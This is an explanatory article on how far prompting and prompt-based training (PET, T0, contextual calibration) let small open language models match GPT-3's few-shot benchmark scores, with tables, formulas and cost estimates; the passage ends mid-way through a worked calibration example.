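# Small open language models that match few-shot GPT-3: how far prompting can replace parameters

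## Few-shot prompting, the GPT-3 scores and the open models

Few-shot prompting gets a language model to do a task by putting a few solved examples in its input. The examples show what kind of answer the task calls for, and the model is not retrained. The method became widely known in 2020, when OpenAI published GPT-3, a model with 175 billion parameters, and reported that it could handle dozens of language tasks this way. In *Ask Me Anything*, Arora, Narayan and colleagues (2022) prompted GPT-J, a freely available model with 6 billion parameters, and it matched or beat GPT-3's published few-shot scores on 15 of 20 benchmarks. This result casts doubt on the idea that handling such tasks through prompting requires a model as large as GPT-3.

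Most people use a model's parameter count to guess what it can do, and they have some reason to. *GPT-NeoX-20B* (Black, Biderman and colleagues, 2022) ranks the finding that performance improves predictably with parameter count among the field's most influential discoveries. If better prompts can make up for a factor of almost 30 in parameters, the count is a much weaker guide to what a determined user can get out of a small model. But the published GPT-3 scores may simply have been easy to beat, and the large model might gain just as much from better prompts. Distinguishing these possibilities requires some knowledge of where the GPT-3 scores came from.

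### Prompts and demonstrations

A language model is a program that predicts text. It splits the text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and assigns a probability to every possible next token. Its parameters are the learned numbers behind those probabilities, and "6B" means 6 billion of them. Once training is over, a user steers the model through the prompt, which is simply the text that the model has to continue. Here is a short one:

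```
Anna sold her bicycle on Monday.
question: Anna still owns the bicycle. True or False?
answer: False

The museum closes at six.
question: Visitors can enter the museum at midnight. True or False?
answer:
```

The first three lines are a demonstration, or solved example. The last three contain the item to be answered, and whatever the model writes next counts as its answer. A prompt with one demonstration, like this one, is one-shot. A prompt with k demonstrations is k-shot, and one with none is zero-shot. The prompt format is the wording that stays the same from item to item, such as "True or False?". This format is a restrictive prompt because it calls for one of a few set words. An open-ended question prompt, such as "When does the museum close?", doesn't restrict the form of the answer.

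### How OpenAI produced the GPT-3 scores

Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, trained eight models of one design, from 125 million to 175 billion parameters, each on 300 billion tokens of web text, books and Wikipedia. Each model takes in at most 2,048 tokens at a time, which typically leaves room for 10 to 100 demonstrations. The team drew the demonstrations at random from each task's training set. On SuperGLUE, a collection of eight language-understanding tasks, they used 32 demonstrations, about as many as would reliably fit. They drew a new set for every item, except on WSC and MultiRC, where they used one fixed set throughout. Elsewhere the number of demonstrations ranged from 5 on one reading-comprehension dataset to 100 on a set of multiple-choice questions. More demonstrations usually helped, but not always, so where a dataset had separate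 development and test sets, the team tried a few numbers on the development set and used the best one on the test set.

The GPT-3 team therefore tuned the number of demonstrations somewhat, but seems to have tuned the wording less. The paper's appendix gives one format for each task, and the published score is the score under that format. The one exception the paper mentions is WiC, where the team tried several phrasings and found none that worked well. Webson, Raffel and colleagues (2021) drew attention to this in *Multitask Prompted Training Enables Zero-Shot Task Generalization* when they compared their own model with GPT-3. They reported their model's median score over many prompts per dataset, whereas GPT-3's score came from a single prompt. Schick and Schütze (2020) report in *It's Not Just Size That Matters* that GPT-3's developers told them the exact choice of demonstrations had little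 effect.

A benchmark usually has a development set, whose answers are public, and a test set, whose answers the organisers may keep private. A model can score differently on the two. SuperGLUE's test answers are private, and OpenAI submitted only the few-shot run of its largest model. That run averaged 73.2 on the development set and 71.8 on the test set. The gap was much larger on single tasks such as CB, which fell from 82.1 to 75.6, and WSC, which rose from 75.0 to 80.1.

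Small samples probably account for a fair part of this. *OPT* (Zhang, Roller and colleagues, 2022), which describes Meta's replica of GPT-3, lists 56 items in CB's development set and 104 in WSC's. One item on CB is worth 1.8 points, and the standard error of an 82% score on 56 items is about 5 points, so a lead of two or three points on CB is almost no evidence that one model is better than another. Arora and colleagues nonetheless use the development scores in their comparison with GPT-J.

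### Label scoring and free generation

A model produces probabilities, and there are two common ways to turn those into a right or wrong answer.

Label scoring (also called rank classification) starts from a list of allowed answers. The evaluator computes how probable the model finds each one as a continuation of the prompt, and the highest wins. Since long answers would lose merely by being long, Brown and colleagues mostly compared probabilities per token. For an option c made of n tokens, that amounts to the score

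$$s(c) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log P(c_i \mid \text{prompt}, c_1, \dots, c_{i-1}).$$

On three multiple-choice datasets, dividing an option's probability after the question by its probability after a bare "Answer:" gave better results. This removes the advantage of phrases that are common anyway.

In free generation, the model writes its answer, and the evaluator compares it with the correct one. OpenAI generated these answers with beam search, which keeps the most probable partial answers (four in this case) and extends them in parallel.

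Label scoring and free generation can disagree on the museum item above. Suppose that after "answer:" the model gives "No" a probability of 0.30, "False" 0.06 and "True" 0.04, and spreads the rest thinly over other words. Label scoring compares only "True" and "False", so it picks "False", which is correct. With the same probabilities, free generation produces "No", which a strict evaluator marks wrong because it does not match "False". A bad model can still score about 50% under label scoring by guessing between the two options, but it scores zero under free generation if it never writes an allowed word.

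Something like this seems to have happened with GPT-3. On WiC, a yes-or-no task, the zero-shot score is 0.00 at every size. Guessing under label scoring would have given a score near 50, so the models were presumably generating free text and producing neither "yes" nor "no". Zhang and colleagues call the WiC numbers questionable for a two-answer task. With 32 demonstrations in the prompt, even the 125M model rises to 49.8, which is chance level. It had learned the answer format, but the score gives no evidence that it had learned anything about the task.

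It is not fully clear which GPT-3 scores come from label scoring and which from free generation. According to the GPT-3 paper's general description, two-answer tasks are treated "like multiple choice", with some framed differently. But its appendix lists wrong options beside the right one for ANLI, COPA and ReCoRD, as label scoring requires, and only one target text for RTE, WiC, WSC and BoolQ, which looks more like free generation. The difference probably matters little after 32 demonstrations that all end in "True" or "False", because the model will then nearly always continue with one of the two. It matters more with three demonstrations or none. Arora and colleagues used free generation for GPT-J on all their tasks except COPA, ReCoRD and StoryCloze, reasoning that label scoring makes a task easier.

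### What the benchmarks ask

The first eight benchmarks below make up SuperGLUE. The examples come from the formatted items that Brown and colleagues printed, some of them shortened.

| Benchmark | Task | Example | k for GPT-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ | Answer a yes/no question about a passage | Is the normal force equal to the force of gravity? | 32 |
| CB | Decide whether a text makes a claim true, false or neither | Claim: Manhattan comes cheap | 32 |
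| COPA | Pick the likelier cause or effect from two options | A body cast a shadow because the sun was rising, or because someone cut the grass | 32 |
| RTE | Decide whether a claim follows from a text | Claim: the top quark is the last of six predicted flavors | 32 |
| WiC | Decide whether a word has the same sense in two sentences | "Outfitter" for a safari and for walking boots | 32 |
| WSC | Work out which noun a pronoun refers to | Whose financial support is "his"? | 32 |
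| MultiRC | Mark each candidate answer to a question about a passage as true or false | Who should visit both India and Pakistan? | 32 questions |
| ReCoRD | Fill a gap in a sentence about a news article with the right name | Whose rhetoric did Rabin condemn? | 32 |
| ANLI | Same task as CB, with items selected to be hard for models, in three rounds | Claim: the Gold Coast is a budget-friendly casino | 50 |
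| Natural Questions | Answer a factual question with no passage to consult | Who played Tess on *Touched by an Angel*? | 64 |
| DROP | Answer a question about a passage that needs counting or arithmetic | How many years did a missionary stay before going back to France? | 20 |

CB, RTE and ANLI all test natural language inference, the task of judging whether one statement follows from another. The RTE item on the top quark shows how this task can mislead a model. The passage says only that a bet concerned the particle, which physicists discovered in 1995. Nothing in the passage supports the claim about six flavors, so the correct answer is "False", even though the claim is true. "True or False?" is an odd way to ask whether a text supports a claim, and a model that answers from what it learned about quarks in training gets the item wrong. Some failures on RTE may therefore be due to the question's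 wording as much as to the model.

On Natural Questions, GPT-3 had to answer from facts stored in its parameters during training, and rewording the question can't supply a missing fact. The 175B model scored 29.9 and the 6.7B model 17.0. The 175B model scored 36.5 on DROP, where the passage contains the information needed. On ANLI, where guessing gives about 33, its three scores were 36.8, 34.0 and 40.2.

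### GPT-3's scores by size

Most later comparisons lean on the smaller GPT-3 models as well as the largest. Schick and Schütze tabulate the few-shot development scores of all eight on SuperGLUE:

| Parameters | Average | RTE | CB (acc. / F1) | BoolQ | MultiRC (exact / F1) | ReCoRD (acc. / F1) | COPA | WSC | WiC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 125M | 50.1 | 52.3 | 42.9 / 26.1 | 43.1 | 6.1 / 45.0 | 69.8 / 70.7 | 67.0 | 58.7 | 49.8 |
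| 350M | 56.2 | 48.4 | 58.9 / 40.4 | 60.6 | 11.8 / 55.9 | 77.2 / 77.9 | 64.0 | 60.6 | 55.0 |
| 760M | 56.8 | 46.9 | 53.6 / 32.6 | 62.0 | 16.8 / 64.2 | 81.3 / 82.1 | 72.0 | 54.8 | 53.0 |
| 1.3B | 60.0 | 50.9 | 69.6 / 48.3 | 64.1 | 20.8 / 65.4 | 83.1 / 84.0 | 77.0 | 49.0 | 53.0 |
| 2.7B | 64.3 | 56.3 | 67.9 / 45.7 | 70.3 | 24.7 / 69.5 | 86.6 / 87.5 | 83.0 | 62.5 | 51.6 |
| 6.7B | 63.6 | 49.5 | 60.7 / 44.6 | 70.0 | 23.8 / 66.4 | 87.9 / 88.8 | 83.0 | 67.3 | 53.1 |
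| 13B | 66.9 | 60.6 | 66.1 / 46.0 | 70.2 | 25.0 / 69.3 | 88.9 / 89.8 | 86.0 | 75.0 | 51.1 |
| 175B | 73.2 | 72.9 | 82.1 / 57.2 | 77.5 | 32.5 / 74.8 | 89.0 / 90.1 | 92.0 | 75.0 | 55.3 |

For a task with two measures, the average uses their mean. Accuracy ("acc.") is the share of items answered correctly. F1 combines precision and recall. On CB, it gives each of the three possible answers equal weight, so the largest model's F1 of 57.2, compared with its accuracy of 82.1, suggests that it was almost always wrong when one particular answer was the correct one. On MultiRC, "exact" is the share of questions for which the model judges every candidate answer correctly.

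The average rises from 50.1 to 73.2 as the parameter count grows 1,400-fold, although the 6.7B model scores slightly below the 2.7B one. That dip comes mostly from RTE and CB, and the difference on CB is four items out of 56, so the dip doesn't mean much.

GPT-3 175B has 26 times as many parameters as GPT-3 6.7B, which is about the size of GPT-J, and scores 9.6 points higher on average. More than half of that gap comes from two of the eight SuperGLUE tasks, RTE and CB. On ReCoRD the two models are about a point apart, and on WiC neither gets far from chance. So a large share of the gain from the extra parameters is in judging whether a claim follows from a text, under one restrictive prompt. Brown and colleagues took the weak results on such tasks as a sign that GPT-3 has trouble comparing two sentences. But the scores would look much the same if the smaller models had trouble with the prompt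 format, and only a test with other formats can separate the two explanations.

### The open models

OpenAI did not release GPT-3's parameters, so researchers who wanted to try new prompting methods on a model they could run themselves used four families of open models.

| Family | Maker and date | Parameters | Training text | Extra training on prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-Neo, GPT-J, GPT-NeoX | EleutherAI, 2021–2022 | 125M to 2.7B; 6B; 20B | The Pile: 825 GiB from 22 sources | No |
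| OPT | Meta AI, May 2022 | 125M to 175B | About 180 billion tokens, mostly English | No |
| BLOOM | BigScience, 2022 | 560M to 176B | ROOTS: 1.61 TB in 46 natural and 13 programming languages | No |
| T0 | BigScience, 2021 | 3B and 11B | Web text, through the older model T5 | Yes |

EleutherAI, a research collective that set out to build open counterparts to GPT-3, released GPT-J in June 2021 (Clark, 2021, *The scaling will continue until performance saturates*). Training took about five weeks on Google's chips (InfoQ, 2021). According to the model's official description, Hugging Face's *GPT-J 6B*, it was trained on 402 billion tokens with about a twentieth of the computation used for the 175B GPT-3. On HellaSwag, a test of choosing the sensible ending to a story or a set of instructions, the description lists zero-shot scores of 66.1% for GPT-J, 67.4% for the 6.7B GPT-3 and 78.9% for the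 175B model. It cautions that such scores may not be directly comparable because of differences in setup, and that the Pile may contain some test items, a problem GPT-3's training data also had. Still, GPT-J's zero-shot performance looks typical for a model of its size.

GPT-J's training text may have given it an advantage. Black and colleagues found that GPT-J and its 20B successor gain more from demonstrations than other models of similar size, and they suspect the training text is the reason. The Pile includes the question site Stack Exchange, laid out as questions and answers, a format that resembles many prompts. Their evidence on GPT-3 is thin, because they could afford to run it only zero-shot and took its five-shot scores from earlier work, for one set of exam questions. They call the training data the biggest known unknown in any comparison with GPT-3, and the same uncertainty applies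 to GPT-J's 15 wins.

OPT comes closest to a control, because Zhang and colleagues copied GPT-3's sizes, prompts and general setup. Their models roughly track GPT-3's average, though they lag somewhat when given demonstrations. On MultiRC, they could not reproduce the GPT-3 scores even when they ran OpenAI's model through its paid API. They took this as a sign that the two teams may have evaluated the task differently. If so, a published GPT-3 score can depend on procedural details that a careful outside team could not recover, so any result that compares a new run of a small model with an old score for a large one should be treated with caution.

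BigScience, an open collaboration, made the other two families, BLOOM and T0. *BLOOM* (2022) reports that only about 30% of the model's training text is English, so BLOOM models have had less training relevant to English benchmarks than their size suggests. A variant called BLOOMZ was trained further on prompts. Webson and colleagues built T0 in a similar way, by training T5 on many existing datasets rewritten as prompts, so a gain on T0 can't be attributed to prompting alone.

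All of these models are now outdated. Small open models from 2025 and 2026 are typically trained on trillions of tokens instead of hundreds of billions, and most are then trained further to follow instructions and, increasingly, to write out their reasoning before they answer.

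## PET and T0: small models trained further on prompts

In 2020, Schick and Schütze trained ALBERT, a Google model with 223 million parameters, on 32 examples per task phrased as fill-in-the-gap prompts. It matched GPT-3 on SuperGLUE. A year later, BigScience trained T0, a model with 11 billion parameters, on dozens of datasets rewritten as prompts, and it beat most of GPT-3's zero-shot scores. Both methods change the small model's parameters, so their results reflect training as well as prompting.

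### How PET works

Pattern-exploiting training (PET) uses a masked language model, which fills gaps in a text based on the words on both sides of each gap. GPT-3 predicts each word from only the words before it.

A pattern is a template that turns an item into a text with a gap. A verbalizer assigns a word to each possible answer. One pattern for natural language inference puts the claim first, then the gap, then the text. With the museum item from the previous section, it gives:

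```
Visitors can enter the museum at midnight? ___, the museum closes at six.
```

The verbalizer uses "yes" if the text supports the claim, "no" if it contradicts it and "maybe" if it does neither. The model gives each of these words a raw score s for the gap, and PET turns the scores into probabilities:

$$q(y) = \frac{e^{s(y)}}{\sum_{y'} e^{s(y')}}$$

If "no" scores 3.5, "yes" 2.0 and "maybe" 1.0, the probabilities are 0.77, 0.17 and 0.06. So far this is just label scoring with one-word answers. The training then has three steps:

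1. For each pairing of a pattern with a verbalizer, train three copies of the model on the 32 labelled examples. Each copy goes through them about 125 times.
2. Have all the copies jointly label up to 20,000 unlabelled examples. Pairs that were more accurate before training get more weight, and the labels are probabilities rather than single answers.
3. Train one ordinary classifier on these labels. It takes the bare item as input and no longer needs a pattern.

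PET uses several patterns because 32 examples are too few to find out which one works best. BoolQ has three patterns and two verbalizers, which makes six pairs and 18 copies. At the speeds Schick and Schütze report, BoolQ would take 20 to 43 hours on their single consumer graphics card.

A variant called iPET repeats the labelling over three rounds, with a larger training set each time. In each round, every copy gets new examples labelled by a random selection of the other copies. Only their most confident labels are used.

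Schick and Schütze published their data as FewGLUE, which contains 32 labelled examples for each SuperGLUE task, plus the unlabelled examples, which few-shot GPT-3 does not use. Most of the unlabelled examples come from the original training sets, with the answers removed. RTE and CB had too few, so Schick and Schütze took the rest from MNLI, a much larger inference dataset.

### PET's scores against GPT-3

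| Task (test data) | GPT-3 175B | PET | iPET |
|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ | 76.4 | 79.1 | 81.2 |
| CB (acc. / F1) | 75.6 / 52.0 | 87.2 / 60.2 | 88.8 / 79.9 |
| COPA | 92.0 | 90.8 | 90.8 |
| RTE | 69.0 | 67.2 | 70.8 |
| WiC | 49.4 | 50.7 | 49.3 |
| WSC | 80.1 | 88.4 | 88.4 |
| MultiRC (exact / F1) | 30.5 / 75.4 | 36.4 / 76.6 | 31.7 / 74.1 |
| ReCoRD (acc. / F1) | 90.2 / 91.1 | 85.4 / 85.9 | 85.4 / 85.9 |
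| Average | 71.8 | 74.0 | 75.4 |
| Average on development data | 73.2 | 74.1 | 76.8 |

PET scored below GPT-3 on COPA, RTE and ReCoRD on the test data, and on RTE, WiC and ReCoRD on the development data. Neither model does better than chance on WiC. ReCoRD items already contain a gap to fill, so there was little room for better wording and PET used a single pattern. Training also helped little on ReCoRD, raising ALBERT's score on the development data from 84.7 to 86.0, whereas on COPA it raised the score from 72.5 to 95.0.

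PET's lead over GPT-3 is less solid than the averages suggest. On the test data, the lead comes entirely from CB and WSC, and the two models are level over the other six tasks. Nearly all of iPET's further gain also comes from CB. The choice of the 32 training examples matters a lot too. When Schick and Schütze trained PET on three different sets, leaving out the final classifier, its average over CB, RTE and MultiRC was 68.0, 63.2 and 67.6, compared with 65.4 for GPT-3. A swing of almost five points on three tasks moves the eight-task average by nearly two, twice PET's lead on the development data. It is fair to say that PET is about as good as GPT-3, but hard to defend the claim that it is better.

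Neither model comes near full training. An 11B version of T5 trained on the complete SuperGLUE training sets averaged 89.3.

### Patterns, labels and unlabelled data

On the same three tasks, Schick and Schütze removed or replaced one ingredient of PET at a time.

| Setup (development data) | Average of CB, RTE and MultiRC |
|---|---|
| PET with its own patterns | 66.6 |
| PET with GPT-3's prompt formats | 63.1 |
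| PET with both | 68.3 |
| Own patterns, no unlabelled data | 68.0 |
| Both sets of patterns, no unlabelled data | 70.4 |
| Labelled examples without patterns | 43.0 |
| Patterns without labelled examples | 38.5 |
| GPT-3 175B, 32 demonstrations | 65.4 |

Patterns and labelled examples are both necessary. On RTE, ALBERT performs at chance after ordinary training on 32 examples, reaches only 55% with patterns alone, and reaches 69.8% with both. Plausibly, the pattern connects the task to something the model learned in pretraining, and the labelled examples then strengthen that connection.

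PET can work without unlabelled data, but then there is no final classifier, and the user has to keep all the trained copies and run them together. This ensemble did slightly better on average than the final classifier, entirely because of its higher F1 on CB, and did worse on RTE.

In the row with GPT-3's formats, ALBERT uses OpenAI's wording and scores below GPT-3, even after training. On MultiRC, the share of questions it answers fully correctly drops from 37.9% to 25.4%, while GPT-3 scores 32.5%. So PET's lead on these three tasks depends on better wording. That wording might have improved GPT-3's scores too, but Schick and Schütze couldn't test this because they had no access to OpenAI's API.

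They also compared training with prompting inside one model. For this they used XLNet, another small model from 2019, because ALBERT's input limit of 512 tokens is too short for 32 demonstrations. With 32 demonstrations in the prompt, XLNet scored 49.5% on RTE, which is chance, and 56.3% on CB. With PET it scored 60.4% and 88.7%. For a small model of that generation, then, training on 32 examples worked far better on these tasks than few-shot prompting, which achieved very little.

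The result also depends on using ALBERT, which averaged 71.8 on three tasks. RoBERTa, a masked model with 355M parameters, averaged 63.7, slightly below GPT-3. GPT-2, which works like GPT-3 and has 345M parameters, averaged 52.0. Schick and Schütze chose ALBERT because it was the best masked model on SuperGLUE when trained on the full training sets, and 32 examples would not have been enough to show that.

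### Why 223 million parameters understates ALBERT's size

ALBERT has few parameters because its layers share them. Language models of this type pass text through a stack of layers, and normally each layer has its own parameters. In *ALBERT*, Lan, Chen and colleagues (2019) had all layers share a single set, mainly to save memory. The version in PET stores one layer and applies it 12 times. It still needs about as much computation as an ordinary model with the same number of layers, according to Hugging Face's *ALBERT XXLarge v2*.

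It is easy to work out how large that ordinary model would be. The layer's width H is 4,096. Its attention part, which relates the tokens to one another, has four H × H matrices. Its feed-forward part, which processes each token separately, has two matrices of size H × 4H. Together they hold 4H² + 8H² parameters:

$$12H^2 = 12 \times 4096^2 \approx 201 \text{ million per layer}, \qquad 12 \times 201 \text{ million} \approx 2.4 \text{ billion}.$$

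The other 22 million of ALBERT's parameters lie outside the layers. If the layers didn't share parameters, the model would have about 2.4 billion, 11 times the official count. GPT-3 has 785 times as many parameters as ALBERT, but only about 72 times as many as this unshared version would have.

Schick and Schütze point out that PET scores 18 points above the 350M GPT-3, a model of similar size. But ALBERT's computation per token is closer to that of the 2.7B GPT-3, which makes that model a fairer comparison. The 2.7B model averages 64.3 on the development data, about 10 points below PET.

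The 2.4 billion figure measures computation and somewhat overstates ability. When Lan and colleagues trained a small ALBERT with and without parameter sharing, sharing lowered its average score from 81.6 to 80.1, so an unshared model would probably do a little better than ALBERT. In their speed measurements, the large ALBERT trained only about three times more slowly than BERT-large, a standard 334M model, even though it does roughly eight times as much arithmetic per token. This is probably in part because sharing reduces the traffic between chips.

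The gap is smaller still in pretraining computation. Google Research trained this version of ALBERT for 3 million steps, and its published training command processes 4,096 sequences of 512 tokens per step. If the full run used those settings, the model processed 6.3 trillion tokens, counting repeats. A common rule estimates training at six arithmetic operations per parameter per token, which gives about 9 × 10²² operations for ALBERT and 3.2 × 10²³ for GPT-3. Schick and Schütze call their model "greener" because it has a thousandth of the parameters, and it does need less memory and computation to run. But by this estimate, pretraining ALBERT may have taken more than a quarter as much computation as pretraining GPT-3.

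### How BigScience trained T0

PET trains a separate model for each task. Webson and colleagues in the BigScience project wanted a single model that could handle a new kind of task from the prompt alone, without any examples. They started from T5, which had been trained on a trillion tokens of web text to fill in gaps, then on another 100 billion to continue text.

They collected existing labelled datasets and asked volunteers to write prompt templates for them. A template has slots for the parts of an item, such as:

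```
If {premise} is true, is it also true that {hypothesis}?
```

A second template words the correct answer to fit the question, here as "yes", "maybe" or "no". The organisers asked for varied templates. For a dataset of question pairs from the website Quora, one template asks whether two questions are duplicates, and in another an administrator of the site asks whether two posts can be merged. Some templates reverse the task and ask for a plausible question for a given answer. The 36 contributors wrote 2,073 templates for 177 datasets, and T0 trained on 39 of these datasets, with about eight templates each.

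The team left four types of task out of the training: natural language inference, working out what a pronoun refers to, choosing the right continuation of a text, and telling word senses apart. They tested T0 on 11 datasets of these types, so the test measures whether the model can handle a new type of task, not just new items. The separation isn't perfect. Webson and colleagues acknowledge that some question-answering datasets in the training mix may contain questions that amount to inference or pronoun resolution.

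### T0's scores against GPT-3

T0 matched or beat every size of GPT-3 on 9 of the 11 datasets when both were tested zero-shot. The exceptions were HellaSwag and Winogrande, a larger dataset similar to WSC.

Scoring T0 by its median over many prompts, and GPT-3 on a single prompt, probably put T0 at a disadvantage. Webson and colleagues ran GPT-3 through OpenAI's API on RTE with ten prompts. OpenAI's format gave 58.8%, below the published 63.5%, and the other nine gave about 53%, close to chance. They suspect that OpenAI had tuned its format by hand, though the GPT-3 paper neither confirms nor rules this out. T0's median on RTE was 81.2%.

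Other features of the comparison favoured T0. The three rounds of ANLI count as three datasets. WiC counts as a win over GPT-3's zero-shot score of 0.00, which is far below guessing. Schick and Schütze call the reasons for that score unknown. The T0 team also left out LAMBADA, which tests predicting the last word of a passage. T0 scored between 19% and 41% on it, depending on the format and the version of the data, while the 13B GPT-3 scored 72.5%. The team had good reason to omit LAMBADA, because GPT-3's training text contained much of it, but including it would make the count 9 of 12.

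The choice of GPT-3's zero-shot scores matters more than any of these. On RTE, for example, demonstrations raised GPT-3's score from 63.5 to 72.9. The table below compares T0's median zero-shot scores with GPT-3's few-shot scores. It also includes results for T5 before training on prompts and after training with fewer templates.

| Dataset | T5 before training | 1 template per dataset | 5.7 templates | 8 templates (T0) | GPT-3 175B, few-shot |
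|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTE | 51.8 | 79.2 | 74.9 | 81.2 | 72.9 |
| CB | 33.9 | 50.9 | 64.3 | 78.6 | 82.1 |
| ANLI, round 1 | 32.9 | 40.1 | 43.2 | 44.7 | 36.8 |
| ANLI, round 2 | 32.9 | 38.2 | 38.6 | 39.4 | 34.0 |
| ANLI, round 3 | 33.8 | 39.3 | 38.6 | 42.4 | 40.2 |
| COPA | 55.0 | 87.5 | 91.7 | 90.8 | 92.0 |
| WSC | 57.7 | 56.3 | 63.5 | 64.4 | 75.0 |

T0 scores higher than few-shot GPT-3 on RTE and ANLI but lower on CB, COPA and WSC. *Few-Shot Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning is Better and Cheaper than In-Context Learning* (Liu, Tam and colleagues, 2022) averages the two models' scores over T0's held-out datasets and reports 66.9% for T0 and 66.6% for GPT-3. Matching a model 16 times larger without any demonstrations is a strong result.

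### What the number and variety of prompts contributed

Before further training on prompts, T5 scored close to chance on nearly every dataset in the table, although it received the same test prompts as T0. Training with one template per dataset raised its score by 27 points on RTE and 32 on COPA. Increasing the number of templates per dataset from one to an average of 5.7 raised the median score on 8 of the 11 datasets and made scores less sensitive to the wording of the test prompts on 7. Adding the turned-around templates also helped on most datasets, most of all on CB.

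Adding more training datasets had a less regular effect. In Webson and colleagues' full results, RTE fell from 81.2 to 65.0 and CB from 78.6 to 71.4 when the mix grew from 39 to 49 datasets, though both ended above their starting points with 55. This doesn't quite match their description of a steady rise in the median on all five inference datasets. The extra datasets also didn't consistently make the model less sensitive to wording. Sensitivity remained a problem even for T0, whose HellaSwag score rose from 33.7 to 57.9 when the team removed the instructions from the prompt.

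T0's size mattered too. A 3B version trained the same way scored 64.1 on RTE and stayed at chance on ANLI. A Google team trained its FLAN models in much the same way and found that an 8B model got worse on new types of task. Webson and colleagues suggest that T0 avoided this because of T5's gap-filling pretraining and T0's more varied templates, but nobody in either project tested the two explanations separately.

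The most direct evidence that a variety of tasks can replace parameters comes from a company's customer-service data. *ZeroPrompt* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2022) trained Chinese models on up to 800 prompted tasks, most of them from the company's own systems. With 100 tasks, a 0.4B model scored 70.5 on unseen tasks and a 12B model scored 84.8. With 800 tasks, they scored 87.3 and 89.4. The small model scored only 82.5 when trained on ten times as many examples from just 80 tasks, so the variety itself helped. But the test tasks closely resembled the training tasks. On public datasets the average did not rise consistently, and Xu and colleagues limit their conclusion to cases where the training and test tasks are similar.

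### Whether this counts as prompting

One can object that neither PET nor T0 is prompt engineering in the strict sense, which means changing the input and leaving the model alone. Both projects used prompts to train the model. With prompts alone, comparable small models (XLNet, and T5 without the further training) stayed near chance on much of the test. T0 also learned from dozens of human-labelled datasets, so "zero-shot" means only that it saw no examples of the test task. On this view, the two projects show that labelled data and training can replace parameters, which people already knew.

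The reply is that a user with a task to get done cares about the total cost, whatever the method is called. Liu and colleagues worked out that cost in arithmetic operations. In their test a typical item is 103 tokens long, and GPT-3 also has to read 41 demonstrations of 98 tokens each. T0 sends each token through only about half of its parameters, so it needs one operation per parameter per token where GPT-3 needs two:

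$$\text{T0: } 11\times10^{9} \times 103 \approx 1.1\times10^{12}$$

$$\text{GPT-3: } 2 \times 175\times10^{9} \times (41 \times 98 + 103) \approx 1.4\times10^{15}$$

GPT-3 needs over 1,000 times as much computation as T0 for about the same accuracy. Storing and reusing the processed demonstrations would cut GPT-3's computation about 41-fold, but GPT-3 would still need about 30 times as much as T0.

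Liu and colleagues then trained T0 further on the demonstrations themselves, adjusting only a small set of added parameters, and accuracy rose to 72.4%. The training took half an hour on one data-centre chip, cost about $2 and used about as much computation as 20 answers from few-shot GPT-3. The RAFT benchmark is a cleaner comparison than SuperGLUE because nobody can tune a method on its hidden test answers. On its 11 practical classification tasks, with 50 labelled examples each, Liu and colleagues' method scored 75.8%, PET 69.6% and GPT-3 62.7%.

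The cost argument is convincing for anyone with a fixed task and many items to process. Training T0 hardly weakens it, because one run took less than 3% of the chip time used to pretrain T5, and every later user can reuse the resulting model. The argument is weaker for someone with a handful of questions of many different kinds, for whom writing a prompt is much less work than training a model. It also doesn't answer the objection that PET and T0 are good evidence that these benchmarks don't require 175 billion parameters, but poor evidence that a better prompt is enough to do without them.

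Prompt-based training, now called instruction tuning, has since become a standard step in building language models. Developers train a pretrained model on many different tasks phrased as instructions, much as BigScience did with T5. Today's small models therefore already have much of what T0 gained from its training, so better prompts help them less. T0 was an early sign of this, since the prompts from *Ask Me Anything* later improved it only slightly.

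## Contextual calibration: correcting a small model's bias towards certain answers

Contextual calibration changes only how an evaluator turns a small model's probabilities into an answer, whereas PET and T0 train the model. *Calibrate Before Use* (Zhao, Wallace and colleagues, 2021) introduced the method and reported that it sometimes lets the 2.7B GPT-3 outperform the 175B GPT-3, by up to 19.3 points. Size is the main difference between these two models, whereas ALBERT and T0 also differ from GPT-3 in design and training text.

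### Three biases

Zhao and colleagues did much of their analysis on SST-2, a set of sentences from film reviews that the model has to label as positive or negative. They gave GPT-3 2.7B the same four demonstrations in different orders, and its accuracy ranged from 54.3%, close to chance, to 93.4%. With only two demonstrations, the model scored 88.5% when a negative review came before a positive one and 51.3% when the same two reviews were swapped.

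They attribute this instability to three biases. One is majority-label bias, a tendency to give the answer that appears most often in the prompt. When the prompt has only one demonstration, the model often repeats that demonstration's answer. They say this explains why the 2.7B model's accuracy fell from 36.0% with no demonstrations to 25.9% with one on DBPedia, where the model sorts encyclopedia-style texts into 14 categories. The bias also affects open-ended answers. On LAMA, which asks for facts such as a person's birthplace, 50.2% of the model's answers repeated one of the four answers in the prompt, although the correct answer was among those four only 24.7% of the time.

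Recency bias favours answers near the end of the prompt, and it can outweigh the bias towards the more common answer. When the prompt gave three positive reviews followed by a negative one, the 2.7B model labelled nearly 90% of the test reviews negative.

Common-token bias is a model's tendency to predict words that are frequent in its training text. On DBPedia, GPT-3 predicted "book" 11 times as often as "artist", although the two categories are equally common in the dataset. Across the 14 category names, the correlation between a name's frequency on the web and how often GPT-3 predicted it was 0.67.

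The 175B model is unstable too. On CB, its accuracy had a standard deviation of 19.4 points across five random sets of four demonstrations, and 11.3 points with eight. GPT-3's developers told Schick and Schütze that the choice of demonstrations had little effect, which is hard to reconcile with these results, although the developers were using 32 demonstrations.

### How the correction works

These biases mostly push all of a model's answers in the same direction. For one SST-2 prompt, GPT-3 gave most reviews a high probability of being positive, but it gave the positive reviews higher probabilities than the negative ones. Raising the threshold for counting a review as positive from 50% to 68% would have produced 94% accuracy. Zhao and colleagues needed the correct answers to find that threshold, and a few-shot user doesn't have them.

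Contextual calibration estimates the shift without any labelled data. The evaluator keeps the demonstrations and puts a content-free input, such as "N/A", in place of the test item. An unbiased model should find every answer equally likely for this input. The evaluator then divides each answer's probability for the real input x by its probability for the content-free one, and rescales the results so that they add up to 1:

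$$q(y) = \frac{p(y \mid x)\,/\,p(y \mid \text{N/A})}{\sum_{y'} p(y' \mid x)\,/\,p(y' \mid \text{N/A})}$$

In one example from the paper, the prompt contains "Subpar acting" with the label Negative and "Beautiful film" with the label Positive. GPT-3 then rates "N/A" as 61.8% Positive, which leaves 38.2% for Negative. Suppose a lukewarm review gets 55% Positive and 45% Negative. Without calibration the answer is Positive. With calibration:

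$$\text{Positive: } \frac{0.55}{0.618} \approx 0.89, \qquad \text{Negative: } \frac{0.45}{0.382} \approx 1.18$$

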